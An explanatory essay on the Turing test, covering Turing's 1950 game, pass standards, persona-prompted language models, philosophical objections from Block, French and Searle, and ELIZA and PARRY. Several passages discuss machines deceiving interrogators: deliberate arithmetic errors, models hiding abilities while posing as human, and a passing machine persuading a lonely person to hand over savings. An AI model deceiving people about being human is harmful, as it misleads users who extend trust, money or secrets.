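# Machines that pass as human: the imitation test and why passing it has been seen as a sign of danger

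## What the imitation test is and what counts as passing

In the imitation test, better known as the Turing test, a person puts written questions to a hidden conversation partner and tries to work out whether a human or a machine is answering. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now pass it in short text chats when experimenters tell them what sort of person to play. Some people see this as evidence of intelligence, and others see it as a warning. Both interpretations depend heavily on what a machine has to do to pass, which Turing left somewhat unclear.

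### The party game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game played by three people, without a machine. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator sends them questions by teleprinter and must then say which of them is the man. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. If asked about his hair, for example, he might claim to have strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can insist that she is the woman, but this doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing.

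Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" in this game as in the original, and he proposed the question to replace "Can machines think?"

Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" because answering it directly would require defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions followed ordinary usage, an opinion poll would settle the question, which he thought absurd. Ordinary usage also made it hard to argue that a machine could think. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) quotes a dictionary definition of the time that contrasted a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will. By that definition, a thinking machine is a contradiction, so there is nothing to investigate.

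The game avoids the need for dictionary definitions, and because the answers are typed, looks and voice don't affect the result. The interrogator can still ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness (his word for a hidden player) declines to write a sonnet, solves a small chess problem, and takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, answering 105,621 instead of 105,721. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

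Turing admitted that the test favours the human. A machine might think in a quite different way from a man and fail for that reason, just as a man pretending to be a computer would fail when given a long sum. He called this objection a very strong one, but replied that it need not trouble anybody if a machine does play the game well. His reply implies that failing the test proves little about whether a machine can think, so only a pass is informative.

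### What Turing left open

Turing wrote that the interrogator should be "average", and in a 1952 BBC broadcast he added that the judges should not be experts on machines. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) traces the reason to a 1948 report, where Turing observed that people who can explain and predict a thing's behaviour feel little temptation to call it intelligent, which would make experts too hard to convince. Turing did not set a length for the game. The five minutes often associated with it come from a forecast he made, not from the rules. Diane Proudfoot points out in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that he also did not specify how many games a machine must play before it is judged.

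The oddest gap in Turing's description is whether the machine, when it takes the man's part, has to pass as a woman. On a literal reading it does, with a real woman as its rival. But eight pages later Turing described the other player's part as "being taken by a man", which leaves open a game in which a man and a machine both pretend to be women. Graham Oppy and David Dowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, side with the usual view that the machine only has to pass as a human being and that the human witness may be of either sex. They base this on the rest of Turing's paper and his other writings from those years.

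Susan Sterrett's *Turing's Two Tests for Intelligence* (1999) argues that Turing described two tests and wrongly presented them as equivalent, and that the neglected one is better. In the neglected test, the machine has to do at least as well as a man at impersonating a woman, so both are attempting something that does not come naturally. In the familiar test, the machine has to act a part while the human witness can be himself. Sterrett nonetheless allowed in 2020 that Turing may well have used "man" to mean a human being of either sex.

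The woman's presence in the game may have a historical reason. According to Gonçalves, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that gendered behaviour depends on sex hormones, and had imagined setting a mechanical turtle beside a real one so that the real one would expose the fake. On this account, Turing designed the game to answer Jefferson on his own terms. Turing also chose typed conversation as a concession to his critics. He had been content with chess as a test of machine intelligence until they dismissed it as rule-following and insisted on language.

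Gonçalves thinks Turing did not mean anyone to play the game. He reads it as a thought experiment of the kind physicists use, in which one varies the conditions and sees what follows, and he counts four different pairings of players in the paper. Turing himself asked why nobody should gather some interrogators and compile statistics straight away, and answered that he was asking about "imaginable computers", not the ones then in working order. Paul Marks reported in Communications of the ACM that the Cambridge professor Sarah Dillon, speaking at a Royal Society meeting in October 2025, counted seven imitation games and said Turing never expected people to take the paper so seriously. She relied on Turing's student Robin Gandy, who remembered the paper as propaganda that Turing wrote quickly and enjoyed reading aloud.

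But near the end of the paper, Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then "doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes this to mean building a machine that has learned to answer as a human would, with the game as a figure of speech. That seems strained, because Turing's view includes a percentage and a number of minutes, and checking the percentage requires counting verdicts. More likely, Turing thought the experiment was pointless with the computers of 1950 but worth doing later.

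Gonçalves also claims that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specially to pass. He cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing said that arranging a machine's education so that it grows into an intended form would be a gross form of cheating. A strict version of this rule might disqualify a language model that an experimenter has told which character to play. But the rule fits poorly with the 1950 paper, where Turing described a machine programmed to make calculated mistakes.

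### One witness or two

The 1950 game is a three-party test, in which an interrogator questions two witnesses and chooses between them. In a 1952 broadcast, Turing described a simpler two-party test, in which each member of a jury questions and judges a single witness. Proudfoot notes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that Turing saw a weakness in this version, which is that jurors who fear the embarrassment of being fooled might call every witness a machine without much thought. Jurors who call every witness human out of politeness would make the test just as unreliable.

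Direct comparison removes both biases, because the interrogator must pick exactly one of the two witnesses as the human. It is also usually harder for the machine, because the interrogator knows that one witness is a machine, can compare its answers with a real person's, and has that person's help. In a two-party test, the machine only has to sound human enough, which is easier because many real people sound a little odd in a chat window.

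Suppose that in two-party tests interrogators call the machine human 60% of the time and call real people human 80% of the time. A report that most judges thought the machine was human would be true. Now suppose an interrogator questions the machine and a person at once, judges each separately in the same way, and tosses a coin whenever the two judgments agree. The machine wins when it seems human and the person does not (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12), and it wins half of the ties (0.5 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.28). Its win rate, the share of three-party games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human, is 40%, compared with 50% by chance. An interrogator who compared the answers directly instead of tossing a coin would probably identify the machine more often.

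### Four standards of passing

Turing never stated a pass mark, and later writers have proposed several. Under the one closest to his text, the machine passes if interrogators go wrong as often with it as they do with the man and the woman in the party game. The pass mark therefore depends on how well men impersonate women. If men fool the interrogator in 30% of games, the machine needs 30%, and if men are perfect mimics, it needs 50%. Testers have to run the man-woman game as well to find out what the machine needs to score.

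The best-known pass mark, 30%, comes from a forecast by Turing. He believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about $10^9$ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. The machine would then win at least 30% of its games. Oppy and Dowe argue in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this was a prediction about the state of programming around the year 2000, and that an experimenter can adjust the percentage and the minutes. Turing's text surely supports their reading, since he did not write that a machine at that level thinks, and interrogators who are correct 70% of the time can still tell the difference fairly well. In 1952 he was more cautious and put success in an unrestricted test at least a hundred years off.

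A stricter standard requires the machine's win rate to be statistically indistinguishable from 50%, the rate expected if interrogators were guessing. Whether a machine meets this standard depends partly on the number of games. By the usual statistical conventions, winning 6 games out of 20, or 30%, is compatible with guessing, while winning 46% of 1,000 games would count as a real difference. A small experiment therefore makes the standard easy to meet, and failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Win rates can also be well above 50%, which means that interrogators can tell the witnesses apart but are mistaking the machine for the human. It would make little sense to count that against the machine, and some accounts require it to do better than chance.

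In a two-party test, the natural counterpart is for interrogators to call the machine human as often as they call real people human. The machine in the example above fails because it was called human 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the people. A 60% score means very little unless human witnesses are tested under the same conditions.

A machine can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. If it wins 35% of several hundred five-minute games, it has fulfilled Turing's forecast but is plainly distinguishable from a person. One newspaper could therefore report the experiment as a pass and another as a failure, with both giving the correct numbers.

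### Language models and prompts

Turing hoped to get his player by writing a simple "child" program and educating it. The programs that now play the game are large language models, which are made somewhat differently. A large language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. Its developers set those numbers by having the program repeatedly guess the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, and adjusting the numbers according to how accurate the guesses are. To write, the finished model calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. At the Royal Society meeting, Dillon called such models sequence prediction machines that give the most obvious continuation. That is roughly right about the mechanism, although models often choose among several likely continuations. It does not show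 how much ability a program needs to predict well.

After this first stage, developers usually train the model further to answer as a helpful assistant. A prompt is the text the model is given before it writes, including instructions, the conversation so far and the latest question. Changing the prompt can make the same model behave very differently. In an imitation test, an assistant that writes tidy paragraphs and admits to being an AI loses at once. Experimenters may therefore add a persona prompt, which tells the model whom to play, such as a bored student who types in lower case and doesn't recognise many of the things the interrogator mentions. The result then depends on both the model and the prompt.

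### Intelligence, danger, and two kinds of danger

Whether passing shows intelligence is a separate question from whether it shows danger. A shallow program that passes could still persuade a lonely person to hand over their savings, and a system able to shut down a power grid might never pass, because it writes like a machine or does not chat at all. Turing's paper is almost entirely about intelligence. He thought that people who found the idea of thinking machines too dreadful needed consolation more than a counterargument, though he spoke elsewhere of machines taking control.

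The claim about danger can also mean two things. Passing might be a sign of danger, because a machine that can pass as human probably has other abilities, such as planning or manipulation, that do the damage. Or passing might itself cause harm, because people hand over money, secrets or trust when they take the machine for a person.

If passing causes the danger, a label telling users they are talking to a machine should prevent much of the harm. The label would not help if passing is merely a sign of danger, because the machine would still have its other abilities. The two claims therefore need different evidence. To test whether passing is a sign, one would check whether systems that pass are more likely to have dangerous abilities than systems that fail. Testing whether it is a cause would involve comparing what happens when people know what they are talking to and when they don't, with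 the same system in both cases.

Some worries fit neither version neatly. According to Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, complained at the Royal Society meeting that people tell chatbots their most private details because they have a kind of relationship with them. But someone who confides in ChatGPT generally knows that it is a program. If the confiding does harm, the cause is the program's humanlike manner, not a mistaken belief that it is a person, so labeling it as a program would do little to prevent the harm.

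## Does passing as human show intelligence or a mind? The philosophical arguments

People cannot observe one another's thoughts. They infer that other people think from what those people say and do, without needing a theory of what thinking is. Turing argued that the same sort of evidence should count when it comes from a machine. One objection is that only the machine itself could know whether it thinks, but by the same reasoning nobody could know that anyone else thinks. Turing wrote that people rarely argue about this because they keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

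The comparison is good but inexact, because people know more about their neighbours than how they behave. A neighbour has a brain much like their own and learned to talk as a child, so when he complains of a headache, they can assume that his complaint has the same kind of cause as theirs. A machine that types the same words may have produced them quite differently. Its behaviour is therefore good evidence of thought only if thought is the most likely explanation. Many objections to the test are rival explanations, such as that the interrogators were careless, that the machine had stored its replies in advance, or that it had learned from human writing what a thinking person would type.

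### Evidence or definition

Many readers have taken Turing to be defining intelligence as the ability to pass. One problem with this definition is that a machine that passed by luck would count as intelligent. The American philosopher James Moor argued in *An analysis of the turing test* (1976) that if the question "Can machines think?" is too meaningless to discuss, as Turing had said, then nobody can judge whether the game is a good replacement for it. He thought people care about the game only because it seems connected with thinking in the ordinary sense.

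In *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001), Moor defended the test as an inductive one. On this view, passing is evidence of intelligence, roughly as good exam marks are evidence of understanding a subject, but later evidence can outweigh it.

How much evidence a pass provides depends on how often machines that do not think would also pass. To take invented numbers, suppose that before the test someone believes there is a 10% chance that a machine can think, and expects a thinking machine to pass 90% of the time. If unthinking machines pass only 1% of the time, a pass should raise that 10% to about 91%. If they pass half the time, a pass should raise it to only about 17%. Two people can therefore accept the same experimental result and disagree completely about what it shows, because they disagree about what an unthinking machine can do.

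Some critics think that no amount of good conversation could settle whether a machine is intelligent. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) compares their idea of intelligence to a cold. A boy can cough and complain without having a cold, because a cold requires a germ. Defenders of the test think of intelligence as something like fluency in Italian. If someone has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say he was only pretending to be fluent. Shieber notes that the critics disagree about what intelligence requires beyond good conversation.

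### Jefferson and the sonnet

Jefferson, the neurosurgeon whom Turing was answering, would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, "and not by the chance fall of symbols". The machine would also have to know that it had written the work. He did not count artificially signalling pleasure or grief as feeling them, and called such signalling an easy contrivance.

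Graham Oppy and David Dowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, find three ideas in this passage: that only the machine could be certain that it thinks, which Turing answered with the polite convention; that a mind has to be aware of itself; and that an intellect cannot exist without desires and emotions.

Turing answered the rest of Jefferson's complaint with an imaginary oral examination, of the kind used to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it parrot fashion. The examiner asks a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would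 hardly mind the comparison, the machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine an easy contrivance if it could keep this up.

Today's language models can sustain such an exchange, so the example is no longer hypothetical. But it is a better answer to the charge that machines only parrot than to the demand that they feel. A machine that explains why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day has some grasp of how people use the comparison, but it might never have felt flattered or insulted. Turing admitted that there was a mystery about consciousness and said that nobody had to solve it before deciding whether machines think. While that seems reasonable, it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the machine feels anything.

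### Interrogators who are easily fooled

The philosopher Keith Gunderson parodied the test in a 1964 article in *Mind*. He imagined a game in which an interrogator puts a foot through a hole in a wall and has to say whether a man or a woman stepped on it. A box that drops a rock on the foot then replaces one of the players, and the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Gunderson thought it would be absurd to conclude much about the abilities of rocks from this. He argued that thinking covers many activities, and that success at one shows little about the others.

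The obvious reply to Gunderson is that conversation isn't much like stepping on toes, because an interrogator can ask about almost anything. But this matters only if the interrogator uses that freedom. Five minutes of small talk about the weekend is closer to Gunderson's game than an hour of questions about poetry and chess. Experiments are needed to find out what interrogators actually ask.

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that the test is a poor scientific instrument. The machine passes when interrogators fail to notice a difference, so the result depends on the interrogators' skill as well as the machine's. They also thought passing the test was a bad goal for engineers, who would have to spend their time reproducing human mistakes and limitations.

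In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block uses the program ELIZA to show how little it can take to fool people. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the short program in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words and returning stock questions, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block thought it silly to judge whether a machine thinks by how gullible its interrogators are. He noted that interrogators can also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because it has a machinelike style.

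Oppy and Dowe have a fair answer to the example of ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary was not trying to expose a machine, whereas a program that passes Turing's test has to fool people who are, over many games. This requirement reduces the problem of gullibility but cannot remove it. A defender who follows Moor can accept that some gullibility remains, because it only makes fooling a poor interrogator weaker evidence than fooling a good one.

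### Questions that only a human life prepares one to answer

Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that the test is too hard for anything except a human being. He imagined islanders who have seen only one flying animal, the seagull, and who decide that a thing can fly if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, bats and hummingbirds all fail this test, even though they can fly.

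French thought an interrogator could always expose a machine with questions that nobody prepares for. For example, the interrogator could ask the witnesses to rate "Flugblogs" from one to ten as a name for a breakfast cereal. People who share a language and a culture tend to give similar ratings, because the sounds call up associations they have picked up over a lifetime without noticing. A machine that had not lived a human life would give odd ratings, however intelligent it was. So in French's view, the test detects human experience, of which intelligence is only a part.

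This is a good argument that failing proves little, but Turing had already conceded that, and Oppy and Dowe reply that the argument doesn't affect his claim about passing. They add that a machine that refused to lie on moral grounds would fail as soon as someone asked whether it was a machine.

Language models create a different problem for French. He assumed that a machine could acquire these associations only by living something like a human life, but people leave many traces of them in their writing, and a model trained on enormous amounts of text can pick them up. French himself wrote in 2012 that machines with access to recordings of everything a person had heard, read and seen might eventually answer such questions. If they can, the test is less narrow than he feared in 1990, but good answers would then be poor evidence that the machine had lived anything like a human life.

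### A machine that looks up every reply

For his main argument, Block assumed that interrogators always recognise a sensible reply, so the argument doesn't depend on their being foolish. He then described a machine with no intelligence at all that can give a sensible reply to anything they might type.

A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is finite because the words and the time are limited. The programmers keep only the conversations in which everything the second person types is sensible. They may find it easier to be convincing if they imagine a definite character, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine stores these conversations. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. After the interrogator's second sentence, it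 looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

Block's machine would chat like Aunt Bertha on any subject, but he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares this to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learned how he did it would stop admiring his chess. John McCarthy and Claude Shannon had sketched a similar machine in 1956, as Shieber (2006) points out in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, but Block worked it out fully.

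Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, and that some ways of producing sensible replies, such as looking them up, do not count. He did not require the system to work as a human brain does. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they traded with us and wrote for our journals, and psychologists then found that their minds worked on quite different principles from ours.

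Moor can accept all of this. If passing is only evidence, then finding a list inside the machine would outweigh it. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Proudfoot agrees but adds that this doesn't favor Moor's reading in particular, since every reading on which a pass falls short of logical proof has the same advantage. Proudfoot also describes another reply, based on the practical limits of storage, that Jack Copeland finds in Turing's 1952 broadcast.

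### How much storage the table needs

Suppose the interrogator has 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn. The machine needs a reply to each of them, then a reply to each of the 1,000 things that might follow, and so on. For the last of $n$ turns, it needs

$$1{,}000^n = 10^{3n}$$

entries. Four turns take $10^{12}$ entries. At 50 characters each, this comes to about 50 terabytes, which fits on a handful of hard disks. Eight turns take $10^{24}$ entries. With a trillion bits packed into every cubic centimetre, the table would fill nearly half a cubic kilometre. Forty turns take $10^{120}$.

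The last number is roughly how many bits the universe can hold, according to the physical estimate Shieber uses. To be safe, he multiplies it by $10^{80}$ and asks how long a test a memorizing machine of that size could pass. He estimates that English carries about one bit of information per character, or roughly five bits per word, because much of any text is predictable from what comes before. A store of $10^{200}$ bits covers every possible conversation of about 670 bits, or 140 words. At a normal speaking rate of 200 words a minute, the machine would run out of stored conversation in less than a minute.

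The estimate of 1,000 inputs a turn is very low, only ten bits or about two words, which is why forty turns sounds like much more than a minute. If each of the interrogator's messages has ten words, there are about $10^{15}$ possibilities a turn, and eight turns reach $10^{120}$.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, repeated the calculation with other assumptions. A machine the size of the universe, storing one bit in each of the smallest volumes that physicists ordinarily consider, could keep up a conversation from memorized replies for 36.6 seconds. Making the universe ten times older would add about half a second. If the machine also has to fetch its replies from storage no faster than light, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. A more reasonable machine, a mile in radius and with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would last 5.6 seconds, enough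 time for about nineteen words.

The length of the test matters so much because each new turn multiplies the size of the table. Doubling the length of the conversation squares that size. Even if the interrogator had only 1,000 possible inputs at each turn, a company with a thousand times more storage than its rival could last just one more turn. A table could therefore pass a very short test but not one of even moderate length, provided that the interrogator might really type any of the inputs the calculation counts.

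That condition is hard to satisfy because a machine could pass one test by storing replies to the questions that happened to come up, which takes very little space. Shieber therefore has to show that a sample of good replies is evidence of a general ability. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which someone checks a claim by asking randomly chosen questions and accepts a small chance of error. Suppose a machine counts as having the general ability if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations, and the testers require it to succeed in three quarters of the $k$ conversations they try. By his formula, the chance that a machine without the ability passes is less than $e^{-k/16}$. For 1,000 conversations, this is about one in $10^{27}$.

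The formula assumes that testers draw conversations at random from all the possible ones. But real interrogators tend to ask what comes to mind, and similar things come to mind for many people. A machine with stored replies to popular questions could therefore last longer than the formula suggests. Block anticipated something like this when he proposed a hybrid with a fairly small number of stored conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. He pointed out that it would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who get bored, misread questions and complain about the length of the test.

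### What is left of Block's argument

Block knew that his machine would be enormous, and roughly estimated that an hour's conversation would require $10^{1500}$ strings of sentences. He argued that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one imaginable exception refutes such a claim. He also suggested that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so that the tapes could fit into something the size of a head.

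Shieber accepts that Block's lookup table is conceivable, so passing cannot be logically sufficient for intelligence. But someone who has just watched a machine pass wants to know what the machine probably is, and it is certainly not a lookup table, which would have to be larger than the universe. This reply to Block seems to me to have no serious gap if the test is long and the questions are varied.

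Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument about the table, and he allows that some other argument against the test might succeed. Block had offered another, about a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. This computer needs no table and can go on for a decade as easily as for an hour, but Block thought that it would be calculating paths and not thinking. The intuition that the machine isn't thinking is much weaker here than with the table. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that he had gone too far in a similar remark about a robot that simulates a person's psychology.

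Shieber's argument applies to language models, which are too small to store a reply for every conversation they can have. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If each turn had 1,000 possible inputs, that would be enough space to store a 50-character reply for every three-turn conversation, but not for every four-turn one. Models can carry on for hundreds of turns, so they must be computing replies to conversations that nobody stored. They may still have memorized many phrases and stock answers, and the arithmetic cannot show whether the rest of what they do amounts to understanding.

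### The Chinese Room

John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a computer could not understand anything merely by running a program, however clever the program was. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. He looks up the characters by their shapes and follows the rulebook's instructions for which ones to pass back. The people outside think they are corresponding with a fluent speaker of Chinese, but Searle doesn't understand a word of it. A computer also has only symbols and rules for handling them, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

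Searle's rulebook can be as sophisticated as anyone likes, so pointing to limits on storage doesn't answer his argument. The usual reply is that he is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and notes, may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that his head would then contain two sets of abilities, and that we can't judge the one that works in Chinese by what he reports in English.

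Shieber calls Searle's starting point an article of faith that is "too woolly to argue against". This is a little unfair, since many people find Searle's example convincing when they first hear it. But the example relies on the intuition that handling symbols can never amount to understanding, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Experiments on language models have made part of the dispute less abstract. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to match a different board position, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position. If understanding a game means keeping track of the board and using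 it to choose legal moves, the model understood Othello to some degree. Someone who agrees with Searle will say that these are still only symbols, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would persuade them otherwise.

### What a pass says about general intelligence

Intelligence, understanding and consciousness need not occur together, and passing the imitation test is not equally good evidence of all three. It is the most direct evidence of what Block called conversational intelligence. General intelligence also requires abilities that a short chat barely tests, such as learning unfamiliar tasks and carrying out long plans.

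Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards, including Turing's. They cited success in imitation tests and what models can do in mathematics, science and other fields. The wider evidence supports their claim more strongly, because a sceptic who thought that a chatbot had merely learned to sound human would have more trouble explaining why it can also solve new mathematical problems.

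The way models pass makes the chat less informative. A model prompted to act like a bored student gives the interrogator little to examine. The model may also have to hide what it knows, since few people can discuss both tax law and Sanskrit grammar. So a model can pass with abilities well above or well below those of the person it imitates. Researchers have to measure whether skill at imitation goes along with other skills, because a philosophical argument can't settle it.

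### Consciousness and imitated signs of feeling

A conscious being has experiences, such as pain or the taste of coffee. People look for signs of experience in animals, which cannot describe it. If a crab tends its wound, or puts up with a shock to keep a good shell but not a bad one, there is some reason to think it feels pain. The evidence isn't conclusive, but the crab isn't drawing on anything written about pain or copying anyone.

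A language model is trained on millions of descriptions of pain, grief and embarrassment, and is rewarded for continuing them as a person would. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, in their 2023 *Aeon* essay *What Has Feelings?*, describe the result as a gaming problem. A system trained on human text can reproduce the signs that people use to recognise feeling, whether or not it feels anything. It can do this without intending to deceive, because its developers trained it to produce humanlike text.

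A model that feels nothing is about as likely to write "that hurt my feelings" as one that does feel something, so by the earlier calculation the sentence should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether the model has feelings. It is even weaker evidence in an imitation test, because the experimenter has told the model to act like a human. Denials have the same problem, because developers can train a model to say that it is only a program with no feelings, and it would say so whether or not it had any.

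This shows that conversation is a bad way to find out whether language models feel anything, not that they feel nothing. That is a problem for Turing's appeal to consistency. Talk about feelings is good evidence in other people partly because we know that they are built as we are and did not learn to talk that way simply by predicting text.

One way around the problem would be to train a model on text with all discussion of inner experience removed, and see whether it raised the subject anyway. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a test along these lines. Such a test would be hard to do with a language model, because people write about their feelings almost everywhere.

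Another approach is to look at how the system works. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed features that scientific theories associate with consciousness and checked several AI systems for them. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, and no obvious technical barrier to building one. A model cannot pass this kind of check by talking well. But they assumed that carrying out the right computations would be enough for consciousness, which Searle would have rejected.

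## Public contests, and the tests proposed to replace the imitation test

While philosophers argued about imaginary machines, programmers were already fooling people with early programs, some of which used only a few dozen keywords. These programs are useful evidence because anyone can find out how they worked, so we know they weren't thinking when people mistook them for humans.

### How ELIZA produced its replies

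ELIZA was a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to talk to it in private. The paper *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains the program in enough detail for a reader to work through its replies by hand.

Suppose a user types "You are very helpful". ELIZA swaps the pronouns, which gives "I are very helpful", and looks up each word of the original in a dictionary of keywords. It finds "you", which has a list of templates. The first template fits only sentences containing "I remind you of", so it fails. The second fits any sentence containing "I are", so ELIZA takes the words that follow, "very helpful", adds them to one of the template's stock openings, and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time this template fits, ELIZA uses a different opening, so it doesn't repeat itself too soon.

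Some keywords outrank others. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody", and Weizenbaum gave "everybody" the higher rank because people who use the word usually have someone in mind. ELIZA can therefore reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". If it finds no keyword, it prints something like "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark. In the sample conversation, the user types "Bullies", and ELIZA replies by asking whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there. ELIZA produced this reply, which looks like a therapist's insight, by storing a rearranged copy of an earlier sentence containing "my" and printing it when it found no keyword.

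ELIZA was convincing largely because it played a therapist. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and he says "Tell me about boats", you assume that he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that the speaker supplies this reason, along with the knowledge and insight he credits to his listener. Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, which Weizenbaum called "a striking form of Turing's test". He did not think it showed understanding, because he thought a program that understood people would have to draw valid conclusions from what they told it, and ELIZA discarded nearly everything they typed.

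Weizenbaum hoped that explaining how ELIZA worked would make it seem less magical. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), he had meant to build a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret a conversation with a machine, not a chatbot. Other programmers' copies made ELIZA famous as a chatbot, while the original code was lost for over 50 years. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team found the code in Weizenbaum's archives and got it running again on an emulator of the old computer system.

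Douglas Hofstadter gave the name "ELIZA effect" to people's tendency to credit a system that uses ordinary language with much more complicated abilities than it has. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that ChatGPT encourages the same mistake, though it accepts that ChatGPT is far more complex than ELIZA. ELIZA's code proves that it did not understand its users, but people must settle what a language model can do before they can say how far its users overestimate it. ELIZA remains a useful baseline in recent experiments, since interrogators who can't recognise it probably can't recognise most other machines. Users' reactions to ELIZA alarmed Weizenbaum, who had written it, and he became a critic of computing.

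### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, built PARRY, a program that simulated a male patient with paranoia. Unlike ELIZA, it had something like a mood, made up of three numbers for fear, anger and mistrust. PARRY searched each message for signs of hostility. An insult raised anger and a threat raised fear, while friendly or neutral remarks let both fall. It then picked a prepared reply to suit the topic and the three numbers. If anger was high, it might choose a hostile reply such as "Do you know what you are doing?"

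*A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) describes an early trial in which psychiatrists interviewed patients and versions of PARRY by teletype and rated how paranoid each one seemed. Colby's team did not tell the psychiatrists that a program was involved, because people who know this start asking questions designed to expose it. One of the researchers corrected the psychiatrists' spelling before their messages reached PARRY, which was help the human patients did not get.

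The better-known trial came a year later. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, had eight psychiatrists each interview one patient and PARRY, again without mentioning a program. They then posted pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one interview in each pair was with a computer, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right, or 51%. The same exercise with 100 computer scientists brought 67 replies, of which 32 were right, or 48%. (Popular accounts often give 48% as the psychiatrists' score.)

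Both results look like guessing, but 41 replies is a small sample. Colby and Hilf calculated that psychiatrists in general might have been right anywhere from about 36% to 66% of the time. A more serious problem is that the interviewers had no reason to test for a machine, while the judges, who knew about the program, could only read the interviews. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if experts who knew about it conducted the interviews.

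Paranoia also excused PARRY's worst replies. In one published transcript, the doctor asks whether other people at the hospital get on the patient's nerves, and PARRY replies "I shouldn't have come here". This odd answer sounds like a symptom when it comes from a suspicious patient. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) recounts how Weizenbaum mocked the trial by announcing his own model of infantile autism, which responded to everything with silence and could run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

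### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a theatre equipment maker in New York, wanted someone to hold Turing's test instead of only discussing it. He promised $100,000 to the first program to pass in full, and a smaller prize each year for the most humanlike entry. The first contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991.

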